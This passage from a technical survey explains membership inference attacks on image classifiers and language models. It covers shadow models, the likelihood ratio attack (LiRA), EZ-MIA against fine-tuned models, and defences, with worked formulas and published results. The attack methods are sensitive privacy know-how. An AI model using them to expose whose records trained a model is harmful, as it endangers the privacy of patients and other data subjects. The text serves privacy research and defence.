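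Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means roughly that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Evenly spread data in high dimensions have this property. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so a smooth fit probably needs far fewer than *n* × *d* parameters. The theorem gives only a minimum for *L*. A network with enough parameters for a smooth fit may still learn a steep one, because ordinary training does not require the smoothest function that fits the data.

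## Retraining experiments on membership inference in classifiers

The theorems leave open how much an ordinary neural network reveals about one particular record. Researchers measure this by training the same kind of network many times, including the record in a random half of the runs, and comparing the outputs of the two halves. Because the record is assigned at random, a consistent difference must come from its presence. The result applies only to that training procedure and pool of data.

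### Shadow models

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the approach in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017). Their attacker trains several shadow models on data resembling the target model's, then queries each one with records from its training data and records that were not in it. This produces a large set of outputs for which the attacker knows whether the record was a member of the training data. The attacker uses these outputs to train a separate classifier for each class label that distinguishes members from non-members, then applies it to the target's output.

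Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, re-ran the shadow-model attack on networks trained on half of CIFAR-10. On an equal mix of members and non-members, it was right 59.6% of the time, against 59.4% for a simple loss-threshold method, which labels every low-loss record a member. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the shadow-model attack found 0.3% of members and the loss-threshold method practically none.

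The crude method fails on images with low loss. Only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, which is slightly worse than guessing, while all of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. A high loss therefore rules out membership, but a low loss is little evidence of it, since easy images have a low loss anyway. The attack of Shokri and colleagues adjusts for the label but not for the individual image, so it treats an easy image of a mole the same as a strange one.

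### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA (for "likelihood ratio attack"), compares the target's confidence on a record with what is normal for that record. The attacker trains reference models, typically 256 of them, half with the record and half without. For each model the attacker takes the confidence *p* on the correct label and converts it to log-odds:

$$\phi(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

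In log-odds, confidences of 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 0, 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Raw confidences crowd together just below 1, where a normal curve fits them badly. Log-odds spread these values out, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments they roughly follow normal curves.

The attacker fits one normal curve to the log-odds from the models trained with the record and another to those from the models trained without it. That takes only two means and two spreads (standard deviations). The attacker then queries the target model, converts its confidence to log-odds, and divides the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve:

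$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{with}},\sigma^2_{\text{with}})}{\mathcal N(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{without}},\sigma^2_{\text{without}})}$$

The test classifies an example as a member if Λ is above a threshold. If the ratio is exact, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test identifies more members at the same false positive rate. LiRA only approximates the ratio, because it uses one output and assumes normal distributions.

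Suppose the skin clinic's data include an unusual mole. Models trained with the photograph have mean log-odds of 6 on it, models trained without it have a mean of 2, and both spreads are 1. The target's log-odds are 5, which is one spread below the first mean and three above the second. The ratio is

$$\Lambda=\frac{e^{-1^2/2}}{e^{-3^2/2}}=e^{4}\approx 55$$

so this output is 55 times as likely from a model that saw the photograph. For an ordinary mole the means might be 6.0 and 5.8, with the same spread. If the target's log-odds are 6, the ratio is *e*<sup>0.02</sup>, or about 1.02, and the attacker has learned almost nothing. Yet the target is more confident about the ordinary mole (0.998) than about the unusual one (0.993), so an attacker who simply looked for high confidence would pick the wrong photograph.

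The threshold determines the error rates. For the unusual mole, a false positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 5.09 in log-odds, and 82% of models trained with the photograph are above it. The target in the example, at 5, is just below. For the ordinary mole, the same false positive rate requires a threshold of 8.89, and only 0.2% of models trained with that photograph reach it.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels. A version that takes less compute trains models only on data without the record, then tests whether the target model's confidence on the record is surprisingly high for a non-member. It found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack at the same false positive rate.

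LiRA's average success rose with the gap between training and test accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks and networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, all fitted their training data perfectly, but the CIFAR-10 networks had a smaller gap because their test accuracy was 90%, compared with 65% for the ImageNet networks. The CIFAR-10 networks were still easier to attack at very low false positive rates, so a smaller gap did not mean that fewer individual examples could be clearly identified as training data.

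### How far to trust the percentages

Retraining every model on draws from one fixed pool makes the attack look stronger than it is, according to Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*. Two random halves of the same 50,000 images share about half their contents, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. The part of the variance that comes from the choice of data shrinks by a factor of about

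$$1-\frac{N}{N_+}$$

where *N* is the size of each training set and *N*<sub>+</sub> the size of the pool. Training on half the pool halves that variance. If all the variation in the unusual mole's log-odds came from the choice of data, the true spread would be 1.41 instead of 1, and the attack would catch about 40% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% rather than 82%. This is the extreme case, because some of the variation comes from random starting parameters, which the size of the pool doesn't affect.

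They also object to pooling. Few testers can train enough models to measure a 0.1% error rate separately for each record, so they usually merge the scores of all records and apply one threshold. If a tester did this with the two moles and set the pooled false positive rate at 0.1%, the rate would be 0.2% for the unusual mole and practically zero for the ordinary one. Pooling therefore produces the most false positives for the people most exposed to the attack.

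Some records can also be far more vulnerable than the average suggests. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment by Aerni and colleagues (2024) in which, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack's true positive rate was 4% on average but 99.9% for one record.

### The link to memorisation

Feldman's memorisation score compares only how often models label a record correctly when trained with and without it, whereas LiRA uses the whole distribution of the models' confidence.

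A highly memorised record is always vulnerable to membership inference. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the model labels Mrs Jansen's photograph correctly would have a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 20%. The difference between these rates, called the attacker's advantage, equals the photograph's memorisation score of 0.75. The best attack on any record has an advantage at least as large as that record's memorisation score.

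LiRA can often detect an example that has a low memorisation score. It detects the unusual mole 82% of the time, yet about 98% of the models trained without the mole would still classify it correctly, because they would give the correct label more than half the probability. The mole's memorisation score is therefore at most 0.02.

### Removing the most exposed records

If a few unusual records account for most of the risk, a clinic might delete them and retrain. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They trained 200,000 networks on random halves of the data, scored each image by how often LiRA judged its membership correctly, removed the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the process with the remaining 45,000.

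At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack originally found 1.5% of all members, but only 0.1% of those among the 45,000 safer images. Removing the exposed images and retraining should therefore have lowered the rate to 0.1%. It fell only to 0.6%, because some images that had been safe became exposed.

Further experiments ruled out several explanations for the effect. Two separate sets of 100,000 networks gave almost identical scores (a correlation of 0.9998), so the first ranking wasn't noise. Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least vulnerable to the attack, left the attack about as strong as before, so the smaller dataset did not cause the effect. The effect also persisted after duplicate images were removed.

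The most interesting possible explanation was that a network has room to memorise only a limited number of unusual images, so deleting some frees space for others. To test this, the researchers replaced the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images, which should have filled any freed space, but the effect remained.

They favour the explanation that being an outlier is relative. If the clinic deletes its two photographs of a very rare lesion, the next rarest kind becomes the most unusual in the data. Feldman's definition allows for this, since the score depends on the rest of the dataset as well as on the record. A patient who has her photograph deleted may therefore leave another patient more exposed.

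### Better training

Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks were accurate but extremely confident on their training images. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested LiRA against networks whose developers try harder to prevent such confidence. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (about 52,000 photographs of German traffic signs) and Purchase-100 (about 197,000 shopping records), and trained 256 reference models for each set-up. Each record was in the training data of 128 of these models, and each model served once as the target.

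Their baseline copied the original LiRA set-up. The second set-up added ordinary measures against overfitting. For images, these were random rotations and colour changes, pasting patches of one image into another, switching off random neurons during training (dropout), and stronger weight decay. The third fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet (transfer learning), with similar measures against overfitting. The table shows the better of the two full versions of LiRA that they tried. The loss ratio is the average test loss divided by the average training loss.

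| Data | Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Loss ratio | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 93.6% | 6.3 | 71 | 10.3% |
| | Against overfitting | 94.1% | 4.7 | 1.9 | 3.5% |
| | With transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 69.3% | 27.5 | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| | Against overfitting | 68.2% | 11.5 | 1.5 | 3.1% |
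| | With transfer learning | 83.6% | 9.2 | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| GTSRB | Baseline | 98.7% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| | With transfer learning | 98.9% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| Purchase-100 | Baseline | 94.9% | 4.8 | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| | Against overfitting | 93.2% | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.8% |

The ordinary measures cut LiRA's success by a factor of three to five and lowered accuracy by at most about two points. Jebreel and colleagues report a 3.8-fold reduction on CIFAR-10, but they measured it with a version of LiRA that estimates a separate spread for each record. A version with one common spread works better against the better-trained networks, and an attacker would switch to it.

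Transfer learning helped further, although the network architecture also changed. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 that kept the architecture fixed, pretraining on ImageNet still cut the attack's success more than tenfold. These tests measure membership inference only on the fine-tuning data, not on the images used for pretraining.

By Feldman's theorem, the accuracy gap nearly equals average memorisation, so the table also compares memorisation with exposure. Within each dataset, memorisation and exposure fall together, but not in proportion. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary measures cut the gap by a quarter and exposure by two-thirds. CIFAR-100 with transfer learning has a larger gap than baseline CIFAR-10 but less than a quarter of the exposure.

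Jebreel and colleagues prefer the loss ratio as a warning sign because it rose with LiRA's success across 41 set-ups and can be computed without running an attack. It works better as a rough guide than as a safety limit, since LiRA found 4.5% of the baseline Purchase-100 model's members even though the model's ratio was only 1.7.

### What a positive result is worth

An attacker also cares how many of the flagged people are really members. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the attacker has 100,000 candidates. If half of them are members, the attack correctly flags 2,500 and wrongly flags 50, so its precision (the share of flagged records that are members) is 98%. If only 1% are members, it correctly flags 50 and wrongly flags 99, and precision falls to 34%. In general,

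$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and π is the share of candidates who are members. The same reasoning applies to a single record. A ratio of 55, as for the unusual mole, turns a prior chance of 50% into 98%, but a prior chance of 1% into only 36%.

Experiments usually use equal numbers of members and non-members for convenience. The prior probability of membership is far below 1% for an attacker who picks names from a city's population, but may be well above 50% for one who already knows that someone was a patient at the clinic. Even the 36% could matter to an insurer.

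An attacker must also choose the threshold without knowing which records are members, but testers often set it using the target model's own members and non-members. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, this makes precision meaningless. Each CIFAR-10 model had about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of that is a quarter of a record, so the threshold had to be above every non-member's score. Precision was therefore 100% for every version of the attack.

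Jebreel and colleagues instead used the median threshold from the other 255 models. This made little difference against the CIFAR-10 baseline, where precision was still 95% when 1% of candidates were members. Against networks trained with the ordinary measures, LiRA with separate spreads had an average false positive rate of 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate, and its precision fell to 67%. The version with a common spread had a false positive rate of about 0.002% and a precision of 80%. When transfer learning was also used, that version's precision was 59%, and it found fewer than one member in a thousand.

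### Whether the same records turn up again

Jebreel and colleagues tested whether LiRA detects the same records when the experiment is repeated. This would matter to a clinic that ran LiRA once and gave extra protection to the patients it flagged. They ran the whole experiment 12 times on CIFAR-10 with the ordinary measures, changing only the random seeds. For each run, they listed every record that LiRA detected in at least one of the 128 models trained on it. At an intended false positive rate of 0.001%, on average about 50% of the records listed by either of two runs were listed by both. Of the 4,833 records on at least one list, only 367 (7.6%) were on all 12.

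The 7.6% overlap overstates the disagreement between runs, because a record counts only if it appears in all 12 lists. If every exposed record had the same two-in-three chance of being listed in each run, two lists would overlap by 50%, but all 12 would overlap by less than 1%. The observed 7.6% is higher, which suggests that LiRA detects a core of records consistently and many others by chance.

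The likelihood ratios themselves were more consistent between runs. When Jebreel and colleagues ranked all 50,000 images by the gap between each image's "with" and "without" scores, the rankings from two runs had an average correlation of 0.83. Two runs shared 330 of their top 500 images (the top 1%), and about 70% of the images that dropped out of that group stayed within the top 3%.

They infer that vulnerability isn't an intrinsic property of a record. But the near-perfect correlation in *The Privacy Onion Effect* suggests that a record's average exposure is quite stable for a fixed dataset and training procedure, although measuring it took 100,000 networks. With 256 networks and a threshold at the extreme edge of the distribution, much of the disagreement is probably measurement error. However, that paper's scores average over easy and hard decisions, so they don't prove that the most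 extreme detections would be equally stable.

Repeatability isn't much use on its own, either. Jebreel and colleagues cite a comparison of six attacks by Wang and colleagues (2025), in which only the crude loss threshold flagged consistent sets of records, even though it is poor at identifying members.

### Does over-confidence hide members or expose them?

Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2022), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that over-confidence protects privacy, because a network that gives every input near-maximum confidence scores non-members as highly as members. They trained one reference model per target and used it to set a single cut-off for all records. Against one CIFAR-10 network, the attack that flagged every image with a high top confidence score as a member correctly identified 92% of members but wrongly flagged 45%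 of non-members. It also flagged many images from unrelated datasets.

Hintersdorf and colleagues then used label smoothing to improve the calibration of a network that recognises dog breeds. Label smoothing trains a network to give the correct label a probability slightly below 1 and to divide the remainder among the other labels. It cut the calibration error from 25% to 6%, but it also made the attack stronger. They conclude that calibrating a model reduces privacy.

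The other changes they tried do not support this. In the table, attack strength is the chance that the classifier's top confidence is higher for a random member than for a random non-member, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Dog-breed network | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Attack strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.7% | 25.1% | 78.1% |
| Label smoothing | 64.7% | 5.8% | 85.6% |
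| Laplace approximation | 59.6% | 5.6% | 78.2% |
| Temperature of 10 | 59.7% | 51.0% | 69.8% |
| L2 regularisation | 48.2% | 11.9% | 61.8% |

A Laplace approximation, which accounts for uncertainty about the weights in the last layer, improved calibration as much as label smoothing did but did not change the attack's success. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, halved the calibration error and weakened the attack, but greatly reduced accuracy. Using a temperature of 10, which divides all the scores by 10 before the softmax, made the network badly under-confident. This weakened the attack that used the top confidence, but an attack that used the top three confidences did as well as before.

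The increase in leakage therefore seems to come from label smoothing rather than from calibration. Several other studies also found it. *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reports that label smoothing improved accuracy on new data but also made the attack more successful. In *Membership-Doctor* (2022), it raised the accuracy of the best attacks on CIFAR-100 models from 97.6% to 98.8%. The paper's explanation is that a smoothed network learns to spread the leftover probability evenly over the wrong labels, and does so more exactly for members, which leaves a recognisable pattern. Chen and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, found that label smoothing raised the attack's true positive rate on one dataset from 3.9% to 5.6%, whereas their own method, which lowers confidence much more, kept leakage low.

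The theory most often cited on the other side comes from Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*. They derive an upper bound on the advantage of LiRA-style attacks and show that it rises with the model's calibration error. Their definition of that error decides the matter. Let *p*\* be the true probability of the record's label. They define

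$$\Delta=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{with}}[p]-p^*}{p^*}$$

where the average runs over models trained with the record. They also assume that models trained without the record have an average confidence of exactly *p*\*. If *p*\* is 0.5 and Δ is 0.2, average confidence is 0.6 with the record and 0.5 without it. If Δ is zero, the two distributions are identical and no attack can work.

In this theory, only models trained on a record are over-confident about it, and Δ is the relative rise in confidence that membership causes. Zhu and colleagues' simulations confirm that the attacker's advantage grows with Δ. But the simulations draw the confidences from the same assumed distributions, so they cannot show what happens when a network is over-confident about all records, whether or not it was trained on them.

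In the unusual mole example, if the network becomes more confident and every log-odds value rises by 2, the means become 8 and 4, the target's value becomes 7, and the ratio is still 55. The ratio also stays the same if every value halves, because the spreads halve too. LiRA should therefore be unaffected as long as the attacker's reference models share the change. An attack that uses one cut-off for everybody should become less accurate, because more easy non-members will score above it. If only the "with" mean rises, from 6 to 8, both kinds of attack should get easier.

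The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Over-confidence shared by members and non-members causes false positives for crude attacks but has little effect on LiRA. Both kinds of attack rely on over-confidence that is confined to members. Jebreel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. With the ordinary measures, the typical confidence on the correct label (the geometric mean, calculated from the average loss) fell from 0.997 to 0.87 for training images, but only from 0.80 to 0.78 for test images. LiRA weakened as the gap between training and test confidence narrowed. None of these studies varies the two kinds of over-confidence separately while running LiRA, so the explanation has not been tested directly.

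Hiding a classifier's confidence scores doesn't prevent membership inference. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) built an attack that uses only the predicted label. It alters the input and checks how readily the label changes, since a network's label tends to be harder to change for inputs it was trained on. This worked as well as attacks that use confidence scores. The only defences that clearly reduced the leakage, even for outliers, were differential privacy and strong L2 regularisation. The L2 result contrasts with the theorem of Tan and colleagues that the same kind of penalty makes oversized linear regression models easier to attack.

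## Membership inference and model size in language models

A language model predicts text one token at a time, and its loss on a passage is the average negative log-probability it gave to each correct token. An attacker can use this loss to guess whether the passage was in the training data, much as earlier attacks did with photographs. However, image classifiers usually train on a small dataset many times, while language models train on trillions of tokens, most of them seen only once. Whether a larger language model leaks more therefore depends heavily on how much text it is trained on and how often that text is repeated.

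### Counting stored bits

Morris and colleagues get their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random text, which has no patterns to learn. Each sequence has 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Encoding a token takes log<sub>2</sub> 2,048 = 11 bits, so encoding a sequence takes 704 bits. No sequence helps to predict another, so if a trained model can encode the sequences in fewer bits, it must have stored the difference.

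When small models are trained for a million steps on larger and larger sets of sequences, the total number of bits they store rises and then levels off. A model with 6.9 million parameters levels off at about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. This limit rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raises the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 stored bits per parameter, so the models use little of the added precision for storage.

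The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to pack the data. Reaching it also takes a lot of repetition. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. A model that sees most of its text once probably stores much less than 3.6 bits per parameter.

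### How much room each passage gets

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes. That is nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. The 7 terabytes must be a compressed size, since it comes to less than four bits per token, and the raw text would be several times larger. If the model divided its capacity equally among the 64-token passages in its training data, each would get about 0.12 bits.

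To find out how much room an attack needs, Morris and colleagues trained models on web text without duplicates and flagged every passage with a low loss as a member. They scored this attack with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, on which coin-flipping gets 0.5. The results roughly followed an S-shaped curve:

$$F_1=\tfrac12\Big[1+1.34\,\sigma\big(-0.034\,(r-33.14)\big)\Big],\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

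where *r* grows in proportion to the amount of data per unit of capacity. (The published formula has this ratio upside down, but the fitted constants make sense only this way round.) With very little data F1 is about 1, and with unlimited data it falls to 0.5.

They then used the curve to choose dataset sizes for two larger models. The third column of the table shows each model's capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter, divided by the number of sequences.

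| Parameters | Training sequences | Capacity per sequence | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | 6.1 million | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| | 13.6 million | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| | 76.8 million | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| | 170.7 million | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Membership inference works about equally well on two models with the same capacity per sequence, even though one is more than 12 times the size of the other. At 33 bits per sequence, the attack is barely better than guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model has less than 1/200 of that capacity per sequence.

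This argument applies only to the average passage. If a passage takes 300 bits to store, 3.6 gigabytes is enough for nearly 100 million of them, and a model need not divide its capacity equally. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more English text than it could store, and found that it had most strongly memorised the passages with the rarest words. Nearly all of the 20 most memorised passages contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token. They had removed duplicates, so repetition cannot explain this. The finding resembles Feldman's result that a learner has to memorise examples that are the only ones of their kind.

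### A stronger attack at seven sizes

A loss threshold is also a crude attack, and a better one might need fewer bits. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) therefore ran LiRA in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using the loss on each text instead of the confidence on a label. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web pages, and used 128 of them for each main test.

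Their main measure is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

In the first comparison, each model was trained for one pass over a dataset with 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a given amount of computation.

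| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly the same result at every size, and they do not know why the results vary so much. The storage argument also implies similar results, since each of these models has about 72 bits of capacity per page of C4, which averages about 400 tokens.

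Training details may be part of the reason. After one pass through the data, the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.573 when ten passes were planned and 0.678 when only one was planned. The researchers attribute this to the learning rate, which falls during training and was still high after the first of ten passes. The gap is about as large as many of the differences in the table, so the table is poor evidence that larger models are safer or more exposed.

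LiRA's decisions about individual pages were also unstable. In a related test, LiRA flagged a typical member in only 54% of the models trained on that member. Even these results may overstate how well the attack works, because each training set was a random half of a fixed pool, the design that Jälkö and colleagues criticise. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, object that Hayes and colleagues did not implement a rival attack, RMIA, as its inventors intended. But they also report that RMIA and LiRA perform about equally well when there are many reference models, so the choice of attack probably doesn't explain the modest results.

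### Fixed data and repeated passes

When Hayes and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 8.4 million pages, LiRA's true positive rate rose with model size at each false positive rate they examined. This is expected from the storage argument, because the smallest model had about 4 bits of capacity per page and the largest had more than 400.

Training on less data did not always increase leakage. With one pass through the data, the 140-million-parameter model was most exposed when trained on about a million pages, with an AUC of 0.753. The AUC was below 0.7 with either 50,000 or 10 million pages. At 128 pages per update, a single pass through 50,000 pages gives fewer than 400 updates, so the model trained on 50,000 pages had probably not learned enough to leak much about any page.

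Repetition had a much larger effect. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its whole dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, although it processed the same number of tokens both times. Ten passes raised the 140-million-parameter model's AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. On a smaller set of 524,000 pages, its AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and close to 1 after thirteen.

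A careful attacker cares most about the true positive rate at very low false positive rates, and AUC can rise without that rate rising. In the test with the 44-million-parameter model, the second pass raised the AUC but not this true positive rate.

### Detecting a passage and reproducing it

Earlier work on model size instead measured whether a model can complete its training text word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginning of a training passage and counted it as extractable if the model's most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. They used the GPT-Neo family, which ranges from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and was trained on a single dataset, the Pile. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points.

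That figure comes from a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text. In a random sample of passages of 1,000 tokens, the largest model completed 7% and the smallest 4%. GPT-2 models of similar sizes, trained on different data, served as a control. Given the same prompts, they completed far fewer passages and barely improved with size, so the increase did not come only from larger models being better at predicting text.

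Every GPT-Neo model was trained on the same data, so this experiment is comparable to the fixed-data test of Hayes and colleagues, and larger models leaked more in both. The erratic results came from the test in which data grew with model size. Developers of recent models often use far more data for a given model size. The 8-billion-parameter model mentioned above had nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, which should make an average passage from its training data harder to detect than in any of these experiments.

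Extraction and membership inference can pick out different passages. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 pages that LiRA most confidently called members of the 140-million-parameter model's training data. Of these, 713 were members, but they could not realistically extract any of them. Even for the easiest one, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the text.

An attacker may be able to detect that a passage was in the training data even if the model will practically never generate it. Suppose training on a 50-token passage raises the probability of each token from 0.30 to 0.33. The passage becomes 1.1<sup>50</sup>, or about 117, times as likely, which an attacker with good reference models might well notice. But its probability is still only 0.33<sup>50</sup>, about one in 10<sup>24</sup>. Conversely, a model can recite a standard software licence because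 thousands of copies were in the training data, but removing one copy makes no noticeable difference, so it is hard to detect whether that copy was included.

### One document in a full-scale training run

The models that Hayes and colleagues trained had far less data per parameter than current ones. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested a more realistic case, OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters that had already gone through 4 trillion tokens. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data and the order in which the model saw them. This allowed Banaei and colleagues to re-run the last 50 billion tokens of the initial training with some documents swapped in. They matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair to insert. The released model, which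 saw neither document, served as the reference. (Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, get a fair comparison without retraining by using text from before and after a saved checkpoint.)

Training on a new document once made each of its tokens about 2% more likely on average. An attack based on this difference had an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Adjusting for each token's predictability raised this to 8.8%. These results relied on a perfect reference model that no real attacker would have, but a model trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as good. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

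Detection is difficult partly because related documents affect one another's likelihood. Training on some scientific papers raised the likelihood of others that Banaei and colleagues never inserted, and this increase was larger than the extra effect of inserting a particular paper. Setting a separate threshold for each source raised the two detection rates to 16.5% and 31.4%.

The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of times a paper appeared. The attack began to catch most papers, at a false positive rate of 1%, somewhere between four and eight appearances. Later training partly erased the effect, and documents from the first sixth of the re-run kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Further training to turn the model into a chat assistant preserved 89% of the average effect.

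The attack may have worked despite the model's small capacity per token because the inserted documents came late in training, when little training remained to overwrite them. A billion-parameter model's storage, divided equally among 4 trillion tokens, would be about 0.0009 bits per token, but the inserted documents gained about 0.03 bits per token.

Membership is much easier to infer for a whole collection than for a single document. When Banaei and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 documents that were either all members or all non-members, the AUC rose to 0.990. A publisher could therefore have good evidence that a developer used its archive without being able to prove it for any single article.

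### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning brings back the conditions that make membership inference easy, a small dataset and often several training passes over it. If the skin clinic fine-tunes a public language model on 10,000 patient letters, an attacker can download the original model and use it as a reference that was not trained on the letters.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, built an attack for this case called EZ-MIA. It uses only the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. At each one, it calculates how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token, then it divides the sum of the rises by the sum of the falls. If the changes are +0.6, +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, the score is 0.9/0.3 = 3. A high score suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data.

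Wrong guesses are informative because training pushes harder on tokens the model predicts poorly, and only members receive this push directly. With cross-entropy, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is its current probability, so a token with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, while one at 0.1 gets a push of 0.9.

Ilić and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. The table shows their results on news articles.

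| Model | Fine-tuning | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | Full | 0.993 | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| | LoRA | 0.553 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | Full | 0.998 | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| | LoRA | 0.835 | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Full | 0.999 | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| | LoRA | 0.840 | 17.6% | 4.3% |

They conclude that the fine-tuning method matters more than model size. That is true of the AUC, but under full fine-tuning, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the larger of the two GPT-2 models exposed nearly three times as many members as the smaller. With LoRA, exposure rose with model size on every measure.

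Adapters can store less. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-text experiment and found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. An adapter with 600,000 parameters at 3 bits each could store 180 bits for each of the clinic's 10,000 letters, while full fine-tuning of the smallest GPT-2 could store about 45,000. Yet 180 bits might be enough to reveal that a short letter was in the training data, so limited capacity probably isn't the only reason LoRA leaked so little in the smallest model. The adapter may not have reached its capacity in a few passes over the data. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration, and Tan and colleagues found that capacity also depends on which layers the adapter modifies.

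The training method also affects how much a model memorises. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the answers of some training examples. An adapter trained to imitate the answers stored 92% of the secret bits. One trained by reinforcement learning stored none, because it was rewarded only when it produced a correct answer itself, and it hardly ever produced the secrets.

Access to the original model also matters for other attacks. Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, attacked two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They reached average AUCs of 0.902 and 0.942 with the original models as references, but only 0.609 and 0.638 without them. The attack in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), which also relies on tokens that are hard for the model to predict, worked even on a fully fine-tuned model with 70 billion parameters.

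### Which words give a record away

A successful membership inference attack on a clinic's letter shows that the letter was in the training data, but not that the model memorised the patient's name. Tao and Shokri examined this by giving each token a membership score based on how much more likely the token is under the target model than under reference models.

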